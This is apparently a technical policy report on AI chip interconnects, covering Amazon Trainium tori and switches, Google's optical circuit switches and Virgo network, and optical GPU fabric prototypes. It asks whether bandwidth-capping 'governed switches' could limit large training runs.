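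*Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) describes the wiring in more detail. A server has eight trays with two chips each. Every chip connects directly to one neighbour on its own circuit board and to three more through a copper backplane, a panel of fixed wiring at the rear of the server. None of these links passes through a switch, and each carries 128 GB/s in one direction. Each chip also has two cables to other servers, which are half as fast, at 64 GB/s each.

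A chip in an UltraServer can therefore send at 4 × 128 + 2 × 64 = 640 GB/s. AWS advertises 1 TB/s between chips, which matches the four links within a server if AWS is counting both directions.

Google's basic cube is also 4×4×4 chips, but optical links on its six faces let Google attach more cubes. Trainium2 has nothing comparable, and its directly linked group is limited to 64 chips. Even the TPU v6e, a smaller Google chip, comes in groups of 256. An UltraServer reaches about 83 petaflops at FP8, roughly one five-hundredth of an Ironwood superpod.

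Larger jobs have to use the scale-out network, which Amazon calls the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) after its network card. AWS gives each 16-chip server 3.2 terabits per second of EFA bandwidth, or 25 GB/s per chip, which is about 26 times slower than an UltraServer's direct links.

In 2024, Amazon was building a cluster called Project Rainier for the AI developer Anthropic. Patel and colleagues put its planned size at 400,000 Trainium2 chips, or 6,250 UltraServers. They expected averaging gradients across the whole cluster to be difficult, and thought Anthropic would need major advances in asynchronous training, in which groups of chips don't wait for one another at every step. A governed switch could act on any training run that spread across UltraServers. However, the same advances would help a developer who wanted to train under a bandwidth cap.

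A cap might interfere less with Anthropic's current use of these machines. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its models and to run reinforcement-learning rollouts, in which a model attempts tasks. Groups of chips can carry out these attempts separately.

### Why Amazon put switches in Trainium3

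AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists two UltraServers for the next chip, one with 64 chips and one with 144. Both use a new packet switch called NeuronSwitch in place of the torus. AWS's reasons for the change include mixture-of-experts models and serving, in which chips produce text one token at a time and any delay slows the output.

The older UltraServer's link layout helps explain the decision. Its narrowest cut, between two pairs of servers, has 32 links of 64 GB/s each, or about 2 TB/s in each direction. This limits an all-to-all among the 64 chips to 128 GB/s per chip, a fifth of what each chip can send.

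Amazon also says that NeuronSwitch doubles the bandwidth within an UltraServer and brings delays between chips to just under 10 microseconds. The switch is probably not the only cause of the higher bandwidth. In their 2025 analysis, Patel and colleagues attribute the doubling per chip to a newer version of PCIe, the standard on which Amazon bases its links. The newer version carries 64 Gb/s per lane instead of 32, so a torus with the same links would have gained as much. With the switches, though, a chip can use that bandwidth to send data to any other chip.

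Amazon did not need very large groups for this purpose. Patel and colleagues think 64 chips are enough to serve mixture-of-experts models with two to three trillion parameters, and they expect the 144-chip version to help noticeably above four trillion. They expected most of the Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into the 64-chip version with switches, because it is air-cooled and fits into older data centres.

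Even these machines send much of their data directly between chips. In the 64-chip version, each chip has 144 active lanes: 64 go straight to the neighbour on the same board, 16 straight to a chip in a second rack, and 64 to switches. More than half of a chip's bandwidth therefore bypasses the switches.

The first switches that Amazon used have only 20 ports each, so some pairs of chips share no switch. Data between two such chips on different boards crosses a switch and a direct link between neighbours, and a chip along the way forwards it. A governed switch could restrict traffic among the boards in one rack, but it could not separate the two racks, because data between them travels over cables that run directly from chip to chip.

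The 144-chip version sends more of its traffic through switches, including traffic between chips on the same board. Patel and colleagues count 368 switches for 144 chips in the design that uses Amazon's first switches, so a regulator who wanted to govern every switch would have to oversee more switches than AI chips. Many of the switches are small components soldered to the same boards as the chips, which would make them harder to inspect or replace than a separate box.

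The larger switches sit in removable trays, and Amazon designed the racks to accept newer trays as better switches became available. That could make it easier to install switches with built-in limits later, though not in the Trainium3 racks that still use the torus.

### Amazon's plans for Trainium4

Amazon gave new details of its next chip, Trainium4, at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. The Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 reported from the conference that Trainium4 will have twice the link bandwidth of Trainium3 and a scale-up domain of up to 1,152 chips, eight times the present maximum (*AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座*, 2026). AWS chief executive Matt Garman said he expects the first UltraServers in production in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026).

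Trainium4 will probably have packet switches inside the domain. A year earlier, Nvidia announced that AWS would use NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips join Nvidia's scale-up network. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* explains that NVLink Fusion connects those chips to Nvidia's switches, in domains of up to 72 chips. Patel and colleagues expected a second version of Trainium4 based on UALink, a rival standard that also uses switches. To build a domain of 1,152 chips, sixteen times as many, with Nvidia's technology, Amazon would need either more layers of switches or direct links between racks. The choice would determine whether a governed switch could divide the domain into smaller groups.

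*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon also plans to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Until now, customers have rented the chips in Amazon's data centres, where Amazon controls all the network equipment. A limit that depended on Amazon's cooperation would not automatically cover a buyer who installed the chips elsewhere.

### Smaller groups from other companies

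Several other companies link chips directly, but in much smaller groups, which are usually fully connected.

| Design | Directly linked group | Layout | Connection to other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 8 chips | Every pair linked | Ethernet packet switches |
| AMD Instinct MI300X | 8 GPUs | Every pair linked | Network cards and packet switches |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 4 chips on a tray | Every pair linked | Ethernet packet switches |
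| Amazon Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 chips | 4×4×4 torus | EFA packet switches |

Training a large model on any of these machines would involve many groups, and so would require packet switches. Among the designs compared here, only Google's pods let thousands of chips train together without packet switches.

### The packet switches between groups

Google still needs packet switches to join its superpods. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes three networks in the company's newest design. Direct links carry traffic within a pod, Virgo carries traffic between pods, and an older network called Jupiter connects the machines to storage and general-purpose computers. Virgo is new with the TPU 8t; earlier TPUs used the general data-centre network for traffic between pods.

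Virgo has two layers of packet switches and can join 134,000 TPU 8t chips, about 14 full superpods. Google gives its bisection bandwidth as 47 petabits per second. Depending on whether that figure counts one direction or both, each chip gets roughly 44 to 87 GB/s. Its direct links provide about 1,200 GB/s, roughly 14 to 27 times as much. Training can also extend beyond one Virgo network. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google's software can now use more than a million TPUs in a single training cluster.

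This division would help a regulator, because Virgo carries data between AI chips, and a cap on its bandwidth would not slow the loading of models and training data from storage. The cap would also have to cover Jupiter, which Google uses to connect separate sites for very large training runs. Google already measures its network at intervals of less than a millisecond to find congestion and slow machines. Those measurements would be detailed enough to show the bursts of traffic from gradient averaging, but an outsider would need to be able to trust them.

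The TPU 8t can move data between its own memory and the network card without sending it through the host computer's processor. An inspector whose software monitors only what the processor handles could therefore miss these transfers, but counters in the network card or the switch would still include them.

Amazon's EFA network runs over ordinary Ethernet switches. AWS divides each switch's capacity into many slow ports, which lets it connect more chips through fewer layers. A 12.8 Tb/s switch has 128 ports of 100 Gb/s. If each switch has p ports, two layers can connect p²/2 endpoints and three layers can connect p³/4. For this switch, that is 8,192 endpoints with two layers and 524,288 with three. With 400 Gb/s ports, the same switch would have 32 ports, and two layers would connect 512 endpoints. Converge Digest reports that Amazon's newest clusters can have up to one million Trainium chips.

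EFA spreads the packets of a single transfer over many paths, so a switch in the middle of the network handles only part of it. An inspector would do better to measure at the edge of the network. According to Patel and colleagues, each Trainium3 network card connects to two top-of-rack switches, and everything it sends must cross one of them. EFA's encryption wouldn't interfere with these measurements.

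Amazon's design, unlike Google's newest, sends traffic between AI chips and traffic to storage through the same top-of-rack switches. A bandwidth cap in those switches would have to distinguish the two kinds of traffic, or it would slow both.

Serving can also need more bandwidth between groups of chips than the proposals for limits assume. Some operators now use one group to process a user's prompt and another to write the answer. The first group has to send the second its intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, which can be very large for a long prompt. 智东西 reports that Amazon plans to process prompts on Trainium3 or Trainium4 and pass the work over EFA to Trainium3SR, a new chip for producing text quickly. According to Patel and colleagues, AWS considers 200 Gb/s per chip enough to send the cache without delaying other work. The average traffic may be far lower, but a pod held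 to the 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest could hardly work this way, so the owner would have to put both groups of chips inside the same pod.

The networks between groups are also getting faster. At re:Invent, Amazon introduced a 1.6-terabit-per-second network card, four times as fast as its predecessor, and first used it in servers with Nvidia GPUs. Faster cards make it easier to train across many groups when no limit applies, but they would not weaken a cap enforced by a governed switch.

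Such a cap would affect the two companies' machines very differently. A cap on EFA could isolate Trainium2 UltraServers from one another, and each has only half as many chips as the pods in Scher and Thiergart's calculation. On Google's newest machines, a cap on Virgo and Jupiter could isolate superpods from one another, but each would still have 9,600 chips, 75 times as many as one of those pods, connected by direct links at full bandwidth.

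## How an optical circuit switch joins chips without reading data

The fibres between the racks of a Google pod pass through optical circuit switches (OCSs), which use mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. An OCS never converts the light back into bits, so it cannot read an address, count bytes or hold traffic to a chosen rate. But the mirrors determine which racks are directly connected. Google can turn them to combine racks into one large machine, divide them into small ones or leave out a failed rack.

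### The path of the light

Google designed its own switch, Palomar, which *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. Light enters through one of a grid of fibres, each with a tiny lens that shapes the light into a narrow beam. The beam hits a mirror reserved for that fibre, which reflects it to a mirror in a second array. The second mirror sends the beam through another lens into the output fibre. Both mirrors tilt about two axes. The first mirror aims the beam at the right place, and the second corrects its angle so that it enters the fibre straight.

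The mirrors are microscopic, gold-coated and made on silicon using micro-electro-mechanical systems (MEMS) technology. Each array has 176 of them, and Google uses the best 136. Any of 136 fibres on one side can therefore connect to any of 136 on the other, though only to one at a time. That gives 18,496 possible pairs, and each switch stores the mirror voltages for all of them.

To join two fibres, the switch applies the stored voltages and then makes small corrections using two cameras, one for each mirror array. Liu, Urata and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lightwave Fabrics* that a separate beam with a wavelength of 850 nanometres illuminates the mirrors, while the data travels at around 1,300 nanometres. Filters send only the 850-nanometre light to the cameras, so the cameras don't receive the data.

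Palomar takes milliseconds to change a connection, and commercial switches of the time typically took 10 to 20 milliseconds. A TPU v4 link could carry 500 megabytes in 10 milliseconds, so an OCS is far too slow to choose a path for each packet. But once the mirrors are in place, the only delay is the light's travel time, about 5 nanoseconds per metre of fibre.

The switch usually loses less than 2 decibels (dB), so at least 63% of the light gets through. Reflections matter more than in an ordinary link because Google sends light both ways along the same fibre. A small device called a circulator at each end separates outgoing from incoming light. Sharing the fibre halves the number of fibres and switch ports, but any light reflected back mixes with the incoming signal.

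A Palomar switch uses at most 108 watts, a fraction of what a packet switch with the same capacity would need. It also works at any data rate. Google has kept the same optical switches through four generations of links, from 40 to 400 gigabits per second, by changing only the transceivers, the devices that convert between electrical signals and light. A regulator therefore can't tell from a list of optical connections how much data they can carry, because the owner could fit faster transceivers without changing the switch.

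### Other ways to switch light

Liu and colleagues compare mirrors with four other technologies.

| Type | How it redirects light | Size listed | Switching time | Light lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMS | Tilts small mirrors | 320×320 | Milliseconds | Under 3 dB |
| Piezoelectric | Moves parts with crystals that change shape under voltage | 576×576 | Milliseconds | Under 2.5 dB |
| Robotic patch panel | Moves fibre plugs | 1,008×1,008 | Minutes per connection | Under 1 dB |
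| Guided wave | Steers light through channels on a chip | 16×16 | Nanoseconds | Under 6 dB |
| Wavelength | Sends each colour of light to a different output | 100×100 | Nanoseconds | Under 6 dB |

The robotic panel is the largest and loses the least light, but it makes one connection at a time. At one minute per connection, it would need more than an hour to make 64, the number each switch in a TPU v4 pod makes for a full-sized job. Liquid-crystal switches, which are not in the comparison, use a voltage to change the polarisation of light and so its path. Liquid crystals typically respond in milliseconds, so they too suit connections that stay in place for a while.

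The guided-wave entry differs from that of Urata and colleagues, who had listed the same type a year earlier as taking milliseconds to switch. Both can be right, because some of these chips steer light by heating the material, which is slow, and others by applying an electric field, which is fast.

Silicon photonics, which builds optical circuits with the methods used for computer chips, belongs mostly to this type. Its switches are hard to build with many ports. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype with eight ports on each side, compared with Palomar's 136. PsiQuantum, a quantum-computing company, plans larger versions. Salience Labs intends its silicon-photonic switch for scale-up networks, according to *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* (Prickett Morgan, 2026). Engineers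 can build a large switch from several small ones, but the losses add up. Two in a row, each with a loss of 6 dB, would let through only about 6% of the light.

### Joining 64 blocks with 48 switches

A TPU v4 pod has 64 racks. Each rack holds a block of 64 chips, wired with copper as a 4×4×4 grid. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google chose this size because the chips and their 16 host computers fit in one rack, while an 8×8×8 block would have needed several.

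Like an Ironwood rack, a TPU v4 block has 96 optical links, 16 from each of its six faces. In a torus, a link leaving the right-hand face must connect to the same position on the left-hand face of either the same block or another one. Google therefore connects each pair of opposite links to the same switch, so the block needs 96/2 = 48 switches, one for each of the 16 positions in each of the three dimensions.

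All 64 blocks connect to all 48 switches in this way. Each switch receives two links from every block, which takes up 128 ports and leaves eight for testing and repairs. When every block is in use, the switches join the 6,144 outgoing links in pairs to form 3,072 connections, a quarter of the 12,288 links in the pod. The other three-quarters are fixed copper links.

Suppose a pod has three blocks, A, B and C. In the table, "A→B" means the switches join A's outgoing face to B's incoming face in that dimension.

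| X switches | Y switches | Z switches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→A, B→B | A→A, B→B | A→A, B→B | Two separate 4×4×4 tori |
| A→A, B→B | A→A, B→B | A→B, B→A | One 4×4×8 torus |
| A→B, B→A | A→B, B→A | A→B, B→A | One twisted 4×4×8 torus |
| A→A, C→C | A→A, C→C | A→C, C→A | A 4×4×8 torus with C in place of a failed B |

None of these changes requires moving a cable. Google calls each resulting group of chips a slice. Slices have no direct links to each other, which Jouppi and colleagues present as a security benefit when several customers share a pod. The host computers can still communicate over the data centre's ordinary network.

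A slice can have any dimensions that are multiples of four, as long as enough blocks are free. Jouppi and colleagues report that on one day in November 2022, about 29% of slices were smaller than a block and so needed no optical connections, and around 8% had 2,048 chips or more. That day, users chose the twisted layout, which speeds up all-to-all exchanges, for 86% of the slices whose dimensions allowed it.

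The best shape depends on the model. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to find the fastest arrangement of a full pod for three language models. A model with 150 billion parameters trained fastest on a 16×16×16 torus. One with 70 billion trained fastest on a 4×4×256 torus, where it ran 3.3 times as fast as on the 16×16×16. This is surprising because the longest path in the 4×4×256 torus is 132 hops instead of 24, and only 32 links cross its middle instead of 512. The search also chose how to divide the model among the chips, so the shape may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that bisection bandwidth matters little for some training jobs.

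### The software that sets the mirrors

Google's Pod Manager, a program that runs on dedicated control servers, decides which ports to join. Zu and colleagues describe what happens when a user asks for an 8×8×8 slice:

1. Borg, Google's job scheduler, chooses eight free blocks. They can be anywhere in the pod.
2. The Pod Manager gives each block a position in a 2×2×2 arrangement and works out which blocks are neighbours.
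3. It converts this plan into pairs of ports. Each of the 48 switches has to make eight connections, or 384 in all.
4. It compares the plan with the existing connections and sends commands only for those that need to change. If a port is faulty, it rejects the plan and Borg proposes other blocks.
5. Once the mirrors have turned, Borg starts the job. Software on the host computers tests the hardware, finds each chip's neighbours and checks that the layout matches the request. It then fills in the routing tables on the chips.

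A customer can choose the shape of a slice but doesn't control the mirrors. The last step also gives Google a second way to learn which chips are connected, independent of the switches' own settings.

Zu and colleagues report that the connections in each pod undergo many tens of thousands of changes a day. Since a full pod has 3,072 optical connections, that is equivalent to rewiring the whole pod at least ten times a day. A human inspector could not approve each change, so any oversight of the settings would have to be automatic.

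### Working around failures

Google adopted optical switches mainly to keep large jobs running when hardware fails. Zu and colleagues found that TPU v4 pods still had about 94% availability for jobs of around 3,200 chips, about three times the size that TPU v3's fixed cabling had struggled to support. Letting jobs route data around a failed optical switch raised availability to 99.98%.

These figures come from pods in normal service, and the two generations differ in more than their cabling, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the switches. Liu and colleagues tried to isolate it with a calculation, assuming that each host computer works 99.9% of the time and that Google keeps enough spare chips to meet a target of 97% availability for the whole system. Under those assumptions, a pod with fixed cabling could run only one 1,024-chip job, using 25% of its chips, while a pod with optical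 switches could run three, using 75%.

Even with high availability, a job halts when a block fails. Borg then assigns it a healthy block, and the job resumes from its last saved state. About 1% of training jobs experience a hardware outage.

Optical switches also fail, and when one does, every block in the pod loses a pair of links. On an average day, 0.08% of host machines and 0.04% of optical switches fail. For a pod with 1,024 hosts and 48 switches, that is roughly one host every 30 hours and one switch every 52 days. If each switch were available 99.9% of the time, all 48 would be working at once only about 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues say that Palomar switches are available more than 99.98% of the time, which raises the figure for all 48 to about 99%.

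If one switch is out of service, software can route packets around it on a longer path. Zu and colleagues tested this on nine workloads and found that training steps took 0.5% to 8.6% longer, and 2.6% longer for the one large language model. An owner could therefore lose one of the 48 switches, because it failed or because an inspector took it out of service, with little slowdown.

### The cost of the optics

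Jouppi and colleagues put the whole optical system, including fibres, transceivers and switches, at less than 5% of the cost of a TPU v4 pod and less than 3% of its power. The 48 switches use at most 108 watts each, or 5.2 kilowatts in total, which is about 1.3 watts per chip.

Liu and colleagues instead compare three ways to connect the same 4,096 chips. The cheapest is a fixed layout with cheap short-range optics in place of the switches. Optical switches add 6% to the cost of that system and 1% to its power, while Google's packet-switched network would add 24% and 10%. The two papers don't quite agree, since the cost of the whole optical system in the first is lower than the extra cost over a fixed layout in the second. Both show that the optics are a small expense, and by Liu's figures, replacing them with packet switches would make the whole pod about 17% more expensive. A rule that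 required packet switches inside pods would impose that cost and a redesign.

### What the switch can record

A packet switch reads each packet's address to choose the port it leaves by, whereas an instruction to an optical circuit switch names only the two ports to connect. *Jupiter Evolving* (Poutievski, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2022) shows the rules that Google's control software sends: whatever enters port 1 leaves by port 2, and vice versa.

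Palomar runs Linux and much of the same management software as Google's packet switches, so it could log which ports it joined and when. It also reports on its own condition, including mirror positions, camera health and the brightness of the monitoring light.

An optical circuit switch cannot record source or destination addresses, packet or byte counts, or anything about the packets' contents. To measure the data passing between parts of its general network, Google collects counts from the servers and adds them up every 30 seconds.

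Although optical circuit switches don't read data, some have a detector on each path that measures the strength of the light carrying it. Google's Palomar switch instead uses cameras, which measure only the alignment of its mirrors. Google was also working on a larger switch, with 300 ports on each side, that would monitor the links more closely. Even measuring the data light directly would mainly show whether a link was on. High-speed links normally transmit all the time and fill the gaps between data with idle signals, so a busy link is about as bright as an idle one.

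The switch also cannot identify the equipment at the far end of a fibre. Google relies on a database of its cabling to know which port leads to which block. If an owner moved a cable without updating the database, the log of connections would be wrong, and the switch could not detect the error.

Despite these limits, a regulator could use the port settings to learn the size of each slice. All 16 switches in a dimension normally make the same connections, so the settings of three switches, one per dimension, would show the shape of every slice of 64 chips or more. An inspector who suspected cheating would have to check all 48 switches and the cables. The settings would not reveal a job that combined several slices over the ordinary network, where traffic does cross packet switches.

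### Changing connections during a job

Google sets the connections of a TPU v4 slice before a job starts and normally keeps them until the job ends. Jouppi and colleagues note that the switch doesn't require this. Changing the connections during training could suit them to each phase, for example by giving more links to gradient averaging when a step ends.

The time this would take depends on how often the connections change. The Llama training run in Scher and Thiergart's example took 6.2 seconds per step. Two changes per step, at 20 milliseconds each, would waste less than 1% of that time. Two changes at each of 60 layers would waste 2.4 seconds, or about 39%. Both figures count only the time the mirrors take to move. The transceivers also need time to lock on to the new signal, and the chips would need new routing tables.

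Liu and colleagues left such changes to future work. *Photonic Rails in ML Datacenters* (2025) explores the idea for the networks that join GPU servers, and contrasts it with the usual practice of reconfiguring a network before a job begins. Zu and colleagues planned the more modest step of bringing in a spare block after a failure and copying the job's state directly to it, without first saving everything to storage.

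Whether connections can change during a job matters for any limit on the number of chips joined at once. If they stay fixed, the settings at the start determine the size of the job's slice until the end. If they can change, a block could exchange gradients with one partner, then another, and so train as part of a group much larger than any slice that existed at any moment. A size cap would then have to count every block connected over a period of time.

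### Optical switches in Google's general network

Google used optical switches in Jupiter, its general data-centre network, before it put them in TPU pods. In Jupiter's original design, packet switches at the top of each rack connected to larger groups of packet switches called aggregation blocks, and a third layer of packet switches, the spine, connected the blocks. Google replaced the spine with optical switches that join the aggregation blocks directly. Poutievski and colleagues report that the redesigned network cost 30% less and used 41% less power.

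The racks and aggregation blocks still have packet switches, which choose a path for every packet. About 60% of the traffic between aggregation blocks goes directly to its destination. The rest passes through the packet switches of one intermediate block, which helps when the direct links are busy.

Jupiter's optical connections change much less often than those in a TPU pod. Its packet switches adjust their routes within seconds or minutes, and simulations suggested little benefit from moving the mirrors more than once every few weeks. Rearranging the connections takes hours, mostly because Google first moves traffic off the affected links and then tests the new ones. Poutievski and colleagues expected large AI jobs to change this, because their traffic is heavier and easier to predict.

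The switches keep their last settings if they lose contact with the control software, but a switch that loses power drops all its connections. Google therefore divides the switches among separate power supplies, so that even a serious fault in a building's power should affect no more than a quarter of them. To cut the links in an emergency, someone would have to switch off the power or send new settings, because disconnecting the control servers would leave the links in place.

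Neither network's optical switches can read data. But in Jupiter, each optical link has a packet switch at both ends, so a governed switch could still measure and limit everything that crosses the link. In a TPU pod, each optical link runs from one AI chip to another, with no packet switch at either end. That would still be true if Google replaced every optical switch with a fixed cable.

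## Whether other operators could build such a fabric

Google designs its own AI chips, links, optical switches and control software, so it can design them to work together. Most other operators buy Nvidia GPUs and the network equipment to connect them. Several research teams have shown that these operators could replace packet switches between GPU servers with optical ones, mostly using parts already on sale. But the largest of these experiments had only 32 GPUs, and most had links far slower than Google's. An operator who wants a full-speed fabric may find it easier to buy or rent TPUs, which Google has begun to supply outside its own cloud.

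### The ports on a GPU

Nvidia's fastest connection, NVLink, joins GPUs within a server or rack. In current 72-GPU racks, it runs through Nvidia's packet switches. It also works without them, but only in small groups. Nvidia's DGX-1 server linked eight V100 GPUs directly, and *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes the V100 with Google's TPU v3 as a direct-link design. In the servers used for *MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), NVLink joined only adjacent pairs of A100s. Nvidia decides which groupings its boards and software support, and a customer probably can't enlarge them by adding cables. NVLink Fusion still uses Nvidia's packet switches.

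Network cards offer a way round this. They use standard Ethernet or InfiniBand, so an operator can run the cable to a packet switch, an optical switch or another server. They are slower than NVLink, though. A 400-gigabit card gives a GPU 50 GB/s each way, as much as one of the six links on a TPU v4. NVLink in a 72-GPU rack gives each GPU 18 times as much, and the links of a TPU 8t together carry 24 times as much. But GPU clusters already use network cards to average gradients between servers, so an operator who only wants to remove the packet switches between servers doesn't need Nvidia to open NVLink.

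Network cards also have few ports. Ding and Kataria (2026) point out in *Opus* that a job combining three forms of parallelism, each arranged in rings, must link every GPU to six neighbours. A recent Nvidia card can divide its 400 gigabits per second among two or four ports, but each kind of traffic then gets only part of the bandwidth.

Nvidia also has some control through its warranties. Liao and colleagues measured traffic on a 128-GPU Nvidia SuperPOD, but warranty restrictions kept them from rewiring it, so they built their prototype from other servers. Such restrictions might not deter a company determined to avoid a legal limit.

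A chip designer who wants a direct-link fabric can provide the ports. Shou and colleagues, at Peking University, the Chinese AI developer StepFun and the photonics company Lightelligence, joined 32 experimental GPUs in a ring. Each GPU had 96 PCIe lanes for links to other servers, giving it roughly 190 GB/s each way, nearly four times as much as a 400-gigabit network card. An all-reduce used 77% of the ring's bandwidth, compared with 82% in an eight-GPU Nvidia H100 server, and the ring's percentage barely changed between 16 and 32 GPUs.

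### Passing on other machines' data

A TPU's built-in router forwards data for other chips, but many network cards discard data meant for another machine. Wang, Khazraee and colleagues (2022) had to solve this problem in *TopoOpt*, when they joined 12 servers, each with one A100, through a robotic patch panel. Their cards used RDMA, a way of writing directly into another machine's memory, and treated any packet with a different machine's address as corrupt. Engineers at Marvell, which developed the cards' firmware, helped the team separate forwarded packets from direct ones so that the servers' operating system could route the forwarded ones. The team also had to modify NCCL, Nvidia's library for collective operations.

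Each server in the prototype had four 25-gigabit ports. The prototype trained about as fast as the same servers did on a 100-gigabit packet switch, which gave each server the same total bandwidth.

Forwarding works less well when every server has data to send to every other server. Wang and colleagues simulated 128 servers training a recommendation model. With little all-to-all traffic, forwarding added 11% to the data crossing the network. At a slightly larger batch size, the design was 2.7 times as fast as a packet-switched network of similar cost. When all-to-all traffic reached 80% of all-reduce traffic, forwarding tripled the load, and each training step took 1.1 times as long as on the packet-switched network.

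An operator can avoid much of this forwarding by changing the connections between GPUs. In many GPU clusters, the first GPU of every server connects to one set of switches, the second GPU to another set, and so on. Engineers call each set of switches and its GPUs a rail. *Rail-only* (2023) proposes removing the spine switches that join the rails, but each rail keeps its own packet-switched network, so a governed switch could still act on the traffic between servers. Opus replaces the packet switches in each rail with an optical switch and changes that switch's connections during training. Data for a GPU on another rail changes rails inside a server.

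### Optics, switches and their cost

An operator can build such a fabric with standard optics. Ding and Kataria connected eight Nvidia L40 GPUs using ordinary 100-gigabit transceivers and a 64-port optical switch from Polatis. George, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used standard transceivers in *RADICAL*, but their silicon-photonic switch was custom-made. The switch connected four GPU servers, which trained six small language models at once for more than five hours.

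Optical ports are also cheap compared with GPUs. Wang and colleagues list about $100 per port for a robotic patch panel and $520 per port for a switch with tilting mirrors. Switching for a GPU with two optical ports would cost about $200 to $1,040, while the GPU can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Commercial switches have enough ports for large clusters. Polatis sells one with 576 ports on each side, which could join 288 GPUs in a rail if each GPU used two ports. With one switch per rail, eight switches could serve 2,304 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, and 72 switches could serve 20,736 GPUs in 72-GPU racks.

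The research teams expect large savings. Ding and Kataria estimate that Opus would cut the cost of a GPU network by a factor of up to 4.27 and its power use by a factor of more than 23. Liao and colleagues estimate an average saving of about half from their partly optical design, and *RailX* puts the cost of its design at less than 10% of a standard packet-switched network's. These estimates cover equipment but not the engineers needed to make an unfamiliar network reliable.

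InfinitePOD, also known as InfiniteHBD, would remove the central switch. Each transceiver contains a tiny optical switch that sends light to one of two other servers or back into its own. If a neighbouring server fails, the transceiver can connect to the next one along. Shou and colleagues estimate the cost at $3.28 for each GB/s of bandwidth per GPU, compared with $5.22 for a TPU v4 pod and $10.63 for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. But they hadn't tested the complete device. Their test board lacked the part that redirects the light, and their 32-GPU ring used fixed optics that the team rewired by hand.

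### Planning the traffic

Training traffic is easier to plan for than most data-centre traffic because it repeats. On Meta's clusters, Wang and colleagues found that a job's traffic pattern stayed the same from one step to the next and that most jobs ran for over 10 hours. A patch panel that takes minutes to rewire is therefore fast enough if it is rewired only before each job. Their software alternates between finding a good way to divide the model for a given network layout and finding a better layout for that division, until the two fit.

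The software can average gradients around a ring that visits the servers in almost any order. With 12 servers, each could send to the server 1, 5, 7 or 11 places ahead. Each of these steps forms a ring through all 12 servers, because none of the four numbers shares a factor greater than 1 with 12. The software splits the gradients among several such rings, which together also provide short routes for other traffic.

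Mixture-of-experts models are harder because their traffic changes from step to step. On the SuperPOD, Liao and colleagues found that all-to-all exchanges took 33% to 55% of the training time for one such model. The heaviest traffic stayed within groups of GPUs that held experts for the same layers, so a separate optical switch for each group could handle it.

The prototype had four servers with eight A100s each. Three of each server's network cards connected to a Polatis optical switch and the fourth to an Ethernet packet switch. The software repeatedly gave the next free optical link to the pair of servers whose transfer would otherwise take longest. The servers trained about as fast as they did with all four cards on Ethernet.

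Research teams have reached different conclusions about changing connections within a training step. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a switch that took 10 milliseconds to change made training slower than fixed connections did. Ding and Kataria estimate that even a 100-millisecond switch would lengthen each step by less than 6.7%. Better planning probably explains much of the difference. Wang's simulation measured traffic every 50 milliseconds and guessed what would come next from that. Opus, the system behind Ding and Kataria's estimate, records the sequence of transfers during the first few steps, then starts each change as soon as the previous group of transfers ends.

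The time available for a change shrinks as a job spreads over more GPUs. In Ding and Kataria's simulation of a large language model, the median gap between groups of transfers fell from 187 milliseconds with 2,048 GPUs to 24 milliseconds with 16,384.

On real hardware, the network cards were much slower than the optical switch. Light returned within 200 milliseconds of a switching command, but the cards' firmware then took about six seconds to report a working link. Turning off automatic speed negotiation cut this to three seconds. Opus changed connections four times per step, so the waits would add 12 to 24 seconds to each step if no other work overlapped with them. Ding and Kataria note that the delay comes from proprietary firmware. Nvidia makes the cards, so an operator would depend on Nvidia to fix the delay, or could instead set the connections once per job, as Google does.

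The software is fairly small. Opus's main components have about 4,000 lines of code and MixNet's about 6,000. The code for Opus and TopoOpt is public.

### What the prototypes leave on packet switches

| Design | Hardware tested | Largest simulation | Training traffic between servers that still uses packet switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoOpt | 12 servers with one A100 each | 1,728 GPUs | None |
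| InfinitePOD | 32 experimental GPUs in a fixed ring | 131,072 GPUs | Mainly gradient averaging and results passed between stages of the model |
| MixNet | 32 A100s | More than 30,000 GPUs | Mainly gradient averaging and results passed between stages of the model |
| Opus | 8 L40s | 2,048 GPUs | None |

InfinitePOD and MixNet use optics for the heaviest traffic, which comes from dividing a single layer among many GPUs. They leave gradient averaging between copies of a model on an ordinary network, where a governed switch could still limit it. TopoOpt and Opus demonstrate gradient averaging over optical links too, but on only 12 and eight GPUs respectively.

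### Who sells optical switches

An operator can buy optical circuit switches from several companies. Liao and colleagues list large switches from Telescent and Calient in the United States and Polatis in Europe, as well as smaller, faster ones from companies such as Lightmatter. They also mention iPronics, a Spanish company whose switches change connections in microseconds.

Some of these switches are already large enough for a fabric on Google's scale. If Google uses 48 switches for a 9,216-chip superpod, as it does for a TPU v4 pod, each needs 288 ports. Calient's largest switch on the list has 320 ports on each side. Such a superpod would need one switch for every 192 chips, so a manufacturer wouldn't have to make many to equip a large operator.

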